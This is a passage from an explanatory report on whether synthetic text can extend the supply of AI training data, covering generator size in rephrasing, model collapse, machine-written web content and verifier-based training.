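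Developers have since adopted rephrasing on a large scale. Nvidia rephrased 2 trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, 2025) lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using rephrasing or gaining from it. Large labs seem to find the method worthwhile, but its popularity isn't evidence that they need strong generators for it.

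### What happens when the generator gets stronger

Niklaus and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They had Gemma 3 models of five sizes rewrite the same good web pages as mathematical word problems with worked solutions. They then trained student models of four sizes on 21 billion tokens each, half rewritten and half original. The scores below are averages over 12 tests, mainly of knowledge, reading and common sense.

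| Student size | 270-million generator | 1-billion generator | 4-billion generator | 12-billion generator | 27-billion generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

For the largest student, moving from a generator with 270 million parameters to one with 1 billion added 2.46 points. Moving from 1 billion to 12 billion added only 0.21, and the 27-billion generator did slightly worse than the 1-billion one. Scores from similar runs repeated with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.49, so a difference of 0.21 could easily be chance. Those repeats reused the same rewritten text, and scores might vary more with a new set of rewrites. With the 2.9-billion student,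 the 4-billion generator scored more than a point below the next smaller and next larger generators, which size alone can't explain. The table rules out a large benefit from generators above 1 billion parameters, but it may not rule out a benefit of half a point.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, measured loss instead of test scores. Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrote the same web pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. The researchers then trained about 200 models with 1 billion parameters each on 5 billion tokens, up to 20% of them from the rewritten text. Training on the 8-billion-parameter model's text consistently gave lower loss than training on the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's questions and answers were about as good for training as the 8-billion model's,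 but its Wikipedia-like text was consistently worse.

The DatologyAI team tested whether a generator's ability predicts the value of its text. Four generators from different developers, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, rewrote pages to train student models with 1 billion parameters. OLMo 2 7B, the generator with the lowest benchmark score (59.6%), produced the best student, which scored 49.9%. Phi-4, the generator with the highest score (66.6%), produced a student that scored 49.5%. All four students scored within a point of each other and well above the 45.5% of a student trained on good web text alone. Four generators are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

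The same team compared Llama 3 generators of different sizes. Students trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter model scored 47.3%, compared with 48.8% for the 3-billion model and 49.2% for the 8-billion model. The team warns that the pattern may differ with more sophisticated methods or harder tests. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that careful rephrasing improves results, but less obviously in showing that small generators are good enough.

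In these pretraining experiments, even the larger students had seen so little text that they were probably weaker than most of the generators. Developers of leading models, by contrast, want their student to become stronger than any existing generator. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, came closer to that situation by using the same model as generator and student. They continued training Llama 3.1 8B on 1.3 million tokens of articles and then asked it questions about them. Training on the original articles raised accuracy by at most 3.5%, while training on up to 840 million tokens of the model's own rephrasings raised it by 16.6%.

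A model can therefore gain from rewriting text for itself, at least when the aim is to learn the contents of particular documents. The gain was much smaller when the questions were less closely tied to the text. Training on anatomy textbooks improved the model's score on general anatomy questions by at most 3.0%, compared with 12.6% from looking up relevant passages in the textbooks.

Kotha and colleagues also varied the generator. For an 8-billion-parameter student, moving from a 3-billion to an 8-billion-parameter generator added 3.8% on the articles, and going up to 70 billion added another 1.2%. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), reports that in these runs a 1-billion-parameter generator was too weak to help and could do harm, and that stronger students gained more than weaker ones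 from the same rewritten text.

These results are evidence against a feedback loop based on rephrasing alone, as Kotha and colleagues point out. They also trained the generator on the articles before it rewrote them, so that it would understand them better, but this made no clear difference.

### Why a small generator may be enough

When a model rephrases a page, the facts come from the page, so the model only has to follow the instructions, preserve the content and write clearly. Once a model does this reliably, a stronger one improves the text little. The size needed depends on the task and the model family. It was about 1 billion parameters for word problems, 3 billion in the DatologyAI comparison and 8 billion in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. Developers have been able to download models of all these sizes since 2024, so they already have models good enough for ordinary rephrasing.

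Past that threshold, variety may matter more than accuracy. Niklaus and colleagues compared small generators from six families and found that models learned most from the text of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Only 57% of the equations in its word problems were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen 3, and 23% of its math outputs contained no digits. Yet models trained on its text averaged 16.55 over four formats, against 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. Qwen 3 had started 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the word "Problem" and used only 40 different openings, while SmolLM2 used 1,897. The researchers think models learn less from such uniform text. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, which could also explain the result, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that training from the effect of variety.

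The instructions mattered more than the generator. With the generator fixed at 1 billion parameters, students trained on pages rewritten as word problems scored 15.31, while those trained on pages rewritten as textbook-like passages scored 11.81. A student trained only on the best public web dataset in the comparison scored 13.77, so some kinds of rewriting gave worse results than no rewriting. A stronger model might help researchers find better instructions, but they would need to find them only once, and a small model could then do the writing.

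Small generators also reduce the compute needed for rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to write 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU hours. They estimate that the 400 billion tokens in *Recycling the Web*, which used a 70-billion-parameter generator, took about 352,000 GPU hours. *RePro* describes a small model, trained specifically to rewrite, that was up to 87 times as fast as the method in *Recycling the Web*.

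*RePro* tested whether rephrasing is a better use of computation than further passes over human text, using student models of 1 billion parameters. One student was trained for four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens of the original text, using the computation that would otherwise have gone to rewriting. The student trained on rewritten text still did better in all five categories of tests.

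### Where stronger generators do help

Average scores can hide gains on harder material. In the experiments with Gemma 3 generators and a 1.2-billion-parameter student, the student's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose with each increase in generator size, from 10.6 with the 270-million-parameter generator to 12.4 with the 1-billion and 14.3 with the 27-billion. This is what one would expect if the student learns more mathematics from word problems with correct solutions.

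The overall average still fell with generators larger than 1 billion parameters, largely because the score on one reading test, SQuAD v2, dropped from 53.8 to 42.1. The simple average of the other eleven tests was 11.1 with the 1-billion-parameter generator, 11.4 with 4 billion, 11.2 with 12 billion and 11.3 with 27 billion. On these tests, larger generators improved mathematics scores and made almost no difference to the rest.

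More demanding instructions also raise the threshold for generator size. The method in *Recycling the Web* has the generator plan and reason about a page before improving it. When Niklaus and colleagues used those instructions, scores rose from 13.7 with a 1-billion-parameter generator to 14.6 with 4 billion, then fell to 14.2 with 27 billion. They also asked the generator to continue a page, which requires material that the page does not contain. For this task, going from 1 to 12 billion parameters raised scores by 1.1 points when the pages were good, but did not raise them when the pages were poor.

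Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, may depend more on the generator than pretraining does. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) used 1,400 examples to fine-tune a student model with 4 billion parameters, then measured how closely the wording of its answers matched reference answers. The score was 0.523 with unfiltered examples from a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and 0.576 with filtered examples from an 8-billion-parameter one. The choice of filter changed the score by at most 0.018 for any one generator, so most of the difference came from generator size. This is mostly consistent with the pretraining results, since several of those studies also found gains from larger generators up to 8 billion parameters.

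Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, are a clearer exception, because a model that can't solve a problem is unlikely to write good working for it. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had a strong reasoning model write 1.2 million solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on them. This raised the student's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 8% to 53%. Solving competition problems takes far more ability than rewriting a web page, so a 1-billion-parameter generator could hardly have written most of these solutions. Developers gained access to this kind of data because models had improved.

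Even so, the strongest available model was not the best teacher. In smaller trials with 31,600 examples each, Guha and colleagues compared solutions from DeepSeek-R1 with solutions from QwQ-32B, a smaller model that scored lower on the same kinds of problems. Models trained on QwQ-32B's solutions did better by 1.9 points on programming and 2.6 on mathematics. So reasoning data may also have a threshold, but a much higher one that rises with the difficulty of the problems. Later models could still add to the supply by solving problems that neither teacher could.

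### Many versions of the same page

A developer with little human text can also have the generator rewrite each page many times. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper, using the approach of their earlier work on unlimited computation. They started with 164,000 web documents, totaling 200 million tokens, and had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 32 Wikipedia-style versions of each. They trained students with 300 million parameters on mixtures of original and rewritten text, adjusting the number of passes and the weight decay for each mixture. Without rewritten text, the best student had a loss of 3.55 on new web text. With 32 versions of each document, the loss fell to 3.41, which they estimate is the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much human text.

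The rewritten documents averaged 708 tokens and totaled about 3.7 billion tokens. They helped as much as about 96 million tokens of fresh web text would have, so each fresh token was worth nearly 40 rewritten ones. The loss had almost stopped falling by 32 versions.

The researchers got more from the same documents by combining the generated text into long "megadocs." One method joined all the versions of a page end to end, with the original last, and raised the data saving to 1.64-fold. They suspect that the order matters because the original is usually more detailed than the rewrites, so predicting it from them is harder and more useful than the reverse. The other method split each page into pieces and had the generator insert an explanation at each break of how the next piece follows from the earlier text. This gave a 1.80-fold saving, and the advantage over simple rephrasing grew as they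 added more generated text.

Much of the improvement came from longer training. With the long documents, students could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting. When Kim and colleagues used the settings that suited simple rephrasing, the long documents still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the amount of generated text.

Two further results suggest the method might carry over to larger models. Students with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from the generated text than students with 300 million, by at least 0.06 in loss. The generated text also helped ensembles, lowering their estimated limit on loss by at least 0.12 compared with training on human text alone.

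A 1.8-fold saving would cover about eight months of growth in demand, if it held at full scale. But the generator came from a family of models trained on around 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as much text as the student had. Part of the saving could therefore come from knowledge the generator had learned from other text, and a developer who has already used the whole web has no other text to draw on. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the method to work without a better-informed generator, partly because larger students gained more and partly because Llama 3.1 8B had improved by training on its own rephrasings. The earlier Llama result involved 1.3 million tokens and questions about specific articles, so it is only weak evidence about pretraining on the web.

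### How much synthetic text can go into the mix

Estimates of the best share of synthetic text range from less than a third to nine-tenths. Kang and colleagues trained about 400 student models on mixes containing from zero to 100% synthetic text, and found the lowest loss at about 30% for rephrased text. That figure is approximate because they tested no shares between 20% and 50% in this search. In longer runs, 33% and 67% gave similar results, though 67% was slightly worse for larger models. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text alone.

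At large data budgets, a model trained on a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than a model trained on web text alone. The web text was unfiltered, though, so a developer could get some of that speed-up by filtering it.

Niklaus and colleagues found that students did well with much more synthetic text. Their average test score rose from 15.1 with 10% synthetic text to 16.8 with 60%, then stayed almost level up to 90%. Removing all the human text lowered scores more for some formats than for others. Students trained on equal parts tutorials and web text scored 14.30, while those trained only on tutorials scored 12.32. For word problems, the two scores were 15.31 and 15.20. Human text mainly helped with common sense, such as choosing a plausible ending to a description of an everyday activity.

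The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss on human-written text, and a student model trained mostly on tutorials gets less training in predicting ordinary prose. Question-based tests are closer in form to the synthetic text. But Kim and colleagues also measured loss on web text, and they got their best results when 75% to 90% of training came from a stream of mostly generated text. With only 200 million tokens of human text, they would otherwise have had to repeat it many more times. The best share of synthetic text may well rise as fresh human text becomes scarcer.

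If rewritten tokens were worth as much as fresh ones, making them 30% of the training data would stretch the supply of human text by a factor of 1.4, enough for about five months of growth in demand. An 80% share would stretch it fivefold, enough for about 22 months. These figures are optimistic because the many rewrites in the megadocs experiments were worth much less than fresh text. All these runs trained student models on an existing model's output only once, so they don't show whether training each new model on the previous one's output would cause model collapse, the gradual loss of variety and accuracy.

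Niklaus and colleagues also tested rewriting on pages that developers normally discard. They replaced half of a student's high-quality web text with tutorials that a 1-billion-parameter model had made from low-quality pages, and the student's score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Tutorials made from high-quality pages raised it further, to 14.3. The DatologyAI team found a smaller difference between sources. Students trained on good web text plus rewritten text scored 48.6% when the rewrites came from ordinary pages and 49.2% when they came from the same good pages. Small generators are again good enough for much of this rewriting.

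Text that a model writes from only a topic or outline did worse. Kang and colleagues had Mistral-7B write textbook chapters this way, and student models trained only on those chapters had a notably higher loss than those trained on web text. Small student models did best when such text made up less than 5% of the mix. A generator writing this way has to supply the facts itself, so a stronger one might make a large difference, but the researchers compared generators only for rephrasing.

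### A test at the frontier

The students in the pretraining comparisons had at most 6.2 billion parameters and were trained on at most 21 billion tokens. Students this small solve few math problems, so they may be unable to learn what a stronger generator adds. The largest generator was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is far weaker than the best models of 2026. A large lab could repeat the comparisons with larger students and stronger generators.

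A lab could collect ordinary web pages, textbooks and research papers, then have an 8-billion-parameter model, a 70-billion-parameter model and its best internal model rewrite them. Each model would produce two versions of every document, one a faithful rewrite and the other a faithful rewrite with missing steps, background and worked examples added. The lab would then train a separate student model on each set of rewrites, using the same number of tokens and mixing in the same human text. It should train another student on as many different rewrites as the 8-billion-parameter model can produce with the best model's computing budget, since a developer could spend the money that way instead.

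Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens would take about 10^23 operations, or 1% of the computation used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The lab could therefore repeat both the rewriting and the training to measure how much scores vary by chance. It should measure loss on recent human writing and performance on difficult problems in mathematics, programming and science.

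If the best model's faithful rewrites produced clearly better students, the threshold found in small experiments would be misleading, and each new model could improve the next one's pretraining data. If only its expanded versions produced better students, the benefit would come from the knowledge and reasoning the model added, and developers would have to check that those additions were correct. If neither did, better models might still supply solutions to harder problems, but using them to rewrite the web would waste computation.

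## Whether training on model output loses information

Rephrasing training text can help a single student model. But if developers trained each new model mostly on text from the previous one, small errors could build up, and a theorem in information theory seems to show that the models' knowledge of the world could only shrink. How much is lost depends on what else enters the training data, such as older human text and people's corrections.

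### What the data processing inequality rules out

The theorem is the data processing inequality. Let X stand for facts about the world, Y for the text a generator learned from, and Z for the text it writes. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. A student model trained only on Z is one more step in the chain, so it can't contain more information about the world than Z does.

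Suppose eight candidates were equally likely to win a village election, and the generator's training text never mentions the result. Identifying the winner takes log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Someone who reads a thousand of the generator's articles announcing a winner will still lack those 3 bits. Suppose a clerk who knows the result then checks one article. If the clerk marks it false, seven candidates remain and the reader's uncertainty falls by 0.19 bits. If the clerk marks it true, the reader gains all 3 bits. The new information comes from the clerk, so the inequality no longer limits the checked articles to what the generator knew.

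*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) generalizes this point. The inequality limits a closed process, in which everything after the original text depends only on that text and on chance. Verifiers, environments and fixed reference texts open the process because they are connected to the facts other than through the original text. Randomness inside the generator has no connection to the facts, so it leaves the process closed.

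gwern lists several such openings in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay defending training on older models' output. Someone who picks the best of 1,024 drafts adds up to 10 bits, and someone who points out a mistake in a draft may add more. Output can also contain information that a developer can't get elsewhere. A company employee might have a chatbot write a public article from private documents, for example. According to gwern, OpenAI says it has deleted GPT-3's original training data, so GPT-3's output may preserve traces of books that later models never read.

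The inequality also doesn't imply any loss when a developer keeps the original text, Y. If the model's output, Z, comes entirely from Y, then Y and Z together contain exactly as much information about the world as Y alone, so information is lost only when the output replaces the original text.

### What computation can add

Ten bits is very little compared with the 1,200 or so needed to specify a 500-token page at a loss of 1.69 nats per token. But most of those 1,200 bits reflect arbitrary choices of wording, so counting bits is a poor guide to what a student can learn from a text.

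One reason is that the inequality ignores limits on computing power. A reader with unlimited computation learns nothing from the statement that 2,491 is 47 times 53, because the factors follow from the number. The statement saves anyone else some work, which could be enormous for a number hundreds of digits long. gwern's example is a language model trained on games played by Stockfish, a chess program. The games contain nothing that the rules of chess don't already imply, but a model could learn from them to play fast chess quite well without searching through possible moves.

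*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games such as Go by playing against itself. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, so by the usual measures of information the trained program has learned almost nothing. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, which depends on how much computation the learner has.

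Epiplexity is defined by compressing a dataset into two parts: a predictive model, and a record of whatever that model fails to predict. Of all the models that run within a fixed computing budget, the definition uses the one that makes the total shortest. The information in that model is the dataset's epiplexity, and the rest is unpredictable noise to a learner with that budget. A list of random passwords has almost no epiplexity, because no model helps to predict it. One line repeated a million times also has little, because a tiny model predicts it. A large computer program has much more. Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

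By this measure, computation can create information. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and applying them repeatedly produces shapes that travel and collide. A learner with enough computation would just run the rules, but one with less has to learn what shapes exist and how they behave, which is more structure than the rules contain.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, but Finzi and colleagues caution that this structure may not help with a particular task. For example, the artificial grids that Stern and colleagues tested did not prepare models for language any better than human text did. Computation can derive new consequences from the information a generator already has, but developers still have to choose which ones are worth learning.

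### Why repeated refitting loses variety

Model collapse is easiest to see with a normal distribution, the bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from one, then fit a new normal distribution to them by taking their average and their variance, the average squared distance from that average. Draw 100 numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and continue. A sample always lies closer to its own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average slightly too small. With n numbers per generation, the expected variance after t generations is

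σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

where σ² is the original variance. With n = 100, the variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to 0.7% after 500. Nothing restores the lost variety, because each generation sees only the previous one's output.

Statisticians usually correct for this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but the correction doesn't prevent the collapse. With it, the variance averaged over many runs stays constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks toward zero. Successive changes multiply, so a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves the variance 4% lower. The average holds up only because the variance becomes very large in a few runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single run, since nobody trains a large language model many times and averages the results.

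Rare facts disappear by a similar process. Suppose each generation of models copies facts at the rate it saw them. A fact expected to appear once in the new dataset has a 37% chance of not appearing, and then no later generation can recover it. A fact expected to appear five times has a 0.7% chance of disappearing. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two sources of error in language models besides finite samples: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit.

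Shumailov and colleagues, who first formalized model collapse, tested it on language models in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, perplexity on real text in the 2023 preprint rose at first, then fell back and leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Later models produced more of the text that was most probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original articles in each round, performance declined only slightly.

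### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They trained successive generations of models in two ways, either replacing the earlier data with each generation's output or adding the output to it. Error kept growing when the data was replaced but stayed bounded when it accumulated.

The bell curve shows why. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model knows the variance and has to estimate only the mean. Each batch of n numbers then adds a random error with variance σ²/n. When batches replace each other, every error carries over in full, so after t generations the total is t × σ²/n. When batches accumulate, the second batch makes up half of the data, the third a third, and so on. Each error counts for correspondingly less, and the total is

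σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first estimate's error if new data replace the old, and 1.6 times if the data accumulate.

This makes disaster less of a worry, but it doesn't show that model output adds to the supply of useful training data. In the example, adding 99 synthetic batches made the estimate worse than using the first real batch alone, while adding 99 real batches would have cut the error to a hundredth.

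Dohmatob and colleagues used that stricter comparison in a 2024 paper on what they call strong model collapse, and concluded that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent a serious decline unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. If a share p of the data comes from a generator whose average is off by δ, an estimate of the average settles pδ away from the true value as the dataset grows, so its squared error can't fall below p²δ². When 1% of the data is synthetic and the generator is off by one standard deviation, this floor equals the random error from a sample of 10,000. Beyond that size, more data with the same mix helps very little.

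| Work | Data for each new model | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Only, or mostly, the last model's output | The first model, trained on real text | Worse predictions and a loss of rare cases |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All earlier data plus new output | Whether error grows without limit | Error stays bounded |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed share of synthetic data | Real data alone | Error stops falling as data grows |

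These results are compatible, but researchers have used the word "collapse" to describe them all. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Two teams looked at the same chart of an image generator trained on faces it had generated. Its error had doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

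Gerstgrasser and colleagues' assumption is the closest to practice, since developers keep old crawls and add new ones, though a developer may train on only a sample of the accumulated text. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to level off in that case too, though nobody had proved it. Dohmatob and colleagues' error floor is a concern for very large datasets, but it comes from a setup with a generator that never improves and a student model that treats all text alike. A language model can partly distinguish its sources. gwern therefore argues that models should be trained on some old model output, so that they learn to recognize it and discount its claims.

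Theories of collapse also allow for good models trained entirely on synthetic text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing if the other learns only from stable sources. In practice, *It's All Training* (2026) describes using 58,000 Wikipedia articles as starting points for almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text in eight languages. It reports that models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on this text, were competitive with open models of similar size. This was only one generation of training on synthetic text, and the model that generated the text had presumably learned from far more human writing than those articles.

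Schaeffer and colleagues expect general performance to hold up but rare material to disappear at an unknown rate. A simple calculation supports both expectations. If each generation only resampled the previous one's data, the time until a single outcome remained would grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. With a quadrillion tokens, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the effect. But more than a third of the facts that should appear once would be missing after one generation. Developers can avoid losing old facts this way by keeping the old text, but new, rare facts are more at risk because they depend on people continuing to write about them.

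### How much of the web models have written

Developers who crawl the web now collect model output whether they want it or not. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl's snapshots since 2019. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

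Their main detector, Open Pangram, makes many mistakes. It caught about 72% of machine-written text in English in one set of tests and 36% in other languages. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, when the web held very little machine-written prose. To check that these were false alarms, the researchers ran a newer commercial detector from the same company on 20,100 of the early pages, and it flagged two.

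Visokay and colleagues built these error rates into a statistical model, which gives a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. That range is probably too narrow. Their second detector was nearly useless on web pages, so the estimate relies mainly on the first. They also assumed that Open Pangram catches the writing of recent models about as often as it caught the test text, which nobody can check on pages of unknown origin.

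*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same detector and archive but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-only pages a month later. The Pew figure is the uncorrected share of pages flagged, but correcting it for a 1% false-alarm rate and a detector that catches 72% of cases raises it only to about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have to have missed more than 70% of the machine-written pages in Pew's sample.

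The two teams may have set the detector differently. It flagged about 1% of Pew's .com pages from 2021, compared with a false-alarm rate of 4.5% on Visokay and colleagues' English-only pages. A stricter setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the machine-written share of English pages could plausibly be between a tenth and a third.

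Estimates for new pages agree more closely. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of websites published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

Machine-written text on the web has little effect on the total supply of human text. If models had written 24% of the web's text, excluding all of it would bring a shortage forward by less than four months at the historical growth in demand. The effect on new text is larger, and it varies by source. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share ranges from about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites to 30% on .com sites. Developers who favor educational pages may therefore take in less machine-written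 text than average, but their filters don't keep it out. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector on two filtered datasets, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, and found that machine-written text rose sharply in both after ChatGPT's release.

### Whether recent web text trains worse models

Hugging Face's 2024 report on building the FineWeb dataset gives the most direct comparison. The team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model. The newest crawls were among the best, even though phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry", had become much more common in them. Hugging Face concluded that synthetic text at least did no drastic harm, but was unsure whether this would hold for much larger training runs.

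That comparison is now old. Visokay and colleagues estimate that only 7% of .com pages contained machine-written text in early 2024, less than a quarter of the 2026 share. Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate unfiltered web text, but their pages date from before 2023, so that finding doesn't settle the question either.

Thomas and colleagues used more recent text. For each of three web datasets, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's pages, from 2013 to as late as 2025, and tested it on all the other years. They measured excess loss, which is how much worse a model predicts a year's text than a model trained on that year does. Excess loss grew steadily with the gap between the years, and grew faster when a model trained on older text predicted newer text.

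This suggests that training only on pages from before 2022 to avoid machine-written text would have a drawback. Part of that drawback may not matter, since a model trained on old pages is also bad at predicting chatbot prose, and few developers care about that. But the web's vocabulary and topics had been shifting long before ChatGPT. Excess loss can't show whether recent text is worse training material overall, because it compares each model with one trained on text from the test year.

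Dolezal and colleagues looked for harm in the text itself. The AI-written pages in their samples were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were. This may reflect what people use models to write, such as product descriptions, rather than how models write. The researchers found no significant rise in false statements or in uniformity of style in months with more AI text, but with only 33 monthly samples, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

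The loss of variety matters less if people publish only the better output. gwern's case for training on old output depends on this selection, and gwern concedes that a random sample from GPT-3 might be useless on average. The web contains both selected and unselected output. An author who rewrites a chatbot's draft adds information, while a site that publishes thousands of unread articles adds almost none. Detectors put both in the same category, so the measured share of machine-written pages is a poor measure of their usefulness for training.

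### An experiment with planted facts

Researchers would get a clearer answer by generating the synthetic text themselves than by sorting recent pages with a detector and training one model on each group. The detector's mistakes would leave both groups mixed. If a third of English pages contain machine-written text and the detector has Open Pangram's error rates, about an eighth of the pages it labels as human would contain some.

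Researchers could take a large body of text from before 2022 and plant invented facts in it, some mentioned once and others ten, a hundred or a thousand times. They would train a model on this text, have it write new pages, train the next model, and repeat this for at least five generations. One chain would train only on the latest output. A second would add each generation's output to all the earlier text. A third would do the same but keep only pages that human editors had chosen and corrected, using reliable sources but without seeing the list of planted facts. A control model would train on the original text alone, repeating it as needed to use the same amount of computation.

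The researchers would then test how many planted facts each final model could reproduce and how well it predicted recent text known to be written by people. If the second chain matched the control on facts mentioned only once or ten times, unselected output would be harmless as long as developers kept the old text. If it did worse, collapse would threaten rare knowledge even under realistic conditions. If only the third chain beat the control, the supply of useful synthetic text would depend on how much output could be checked by people or by programs that can replace them.

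## Whether checked tasks can take the place of human text

Human editors can check only a small part of what models write. For some tasks, a program can check everything by comparing an answer with a known one, running code against tests or going through a proof line by line. A verifier is anything that distinguishes good output from bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes as verifiers models trained to score answers, and hybrids in which a program runs the tests and a model then judges the style. If better models pass more checks and can also create the tasks, developers could make training data without waiting for people to write it.

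### How a verifier turns attempts into data

Suppose a developer asks a model for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13, which is 9. The model makes 16 attempts, writing out its reasoning each time, and a program checks whether each final answer is 9. The developer can then fine-tune the model on the attempts that pass.

Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. In group relative policy optimization, a common method, each attempt scores 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one attempt in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of 3.9 and each wrong attempt gets −0.26. Training then makes the correct attempt more probable and each wrong attempt slightly less probable.

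If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Verifiers make mistakes. If one accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the correct share of the accepted answers is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The table uses 16 attempts per problem and a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers.

| Success rate per attempt | Problems with at least one correct answer | Attempts per correct answer | Correct share of accepted answers |
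|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 10 | 92% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 2 | 99% |

A model whose success rate rises from 1% to 10% therefore solves more than five times as many problems, needs a tenth as many attempts per solution, and produces cleaner solutions. This is the strongest argument that better models expand the supply of training data.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that all problems are equally hard. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Its average success rate was 10%. At that rate, the formula predicts that the model would solve 81% of the problems within 16 attempts, but it solved only 30%. After reinforcement learning, the average rose to 19%, for which the formula predicts 97%, but the model solved 40%. The improved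 model solved the easier problems repeatedly but never solved most of the others.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People have written little mathematics in Lean, so a model had few examples to learn from. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof addressed this shortage by using one model to create problems for another. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. A second model then searched for proofs, and each proof that Lean verified became training material for the next search. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, about 80 for every original problem.

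The translations didn't have to be perfect, because a bad translation usually gives a different problem, and Lean can check a proof of that one just as well. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements, so false ones could be useful too.

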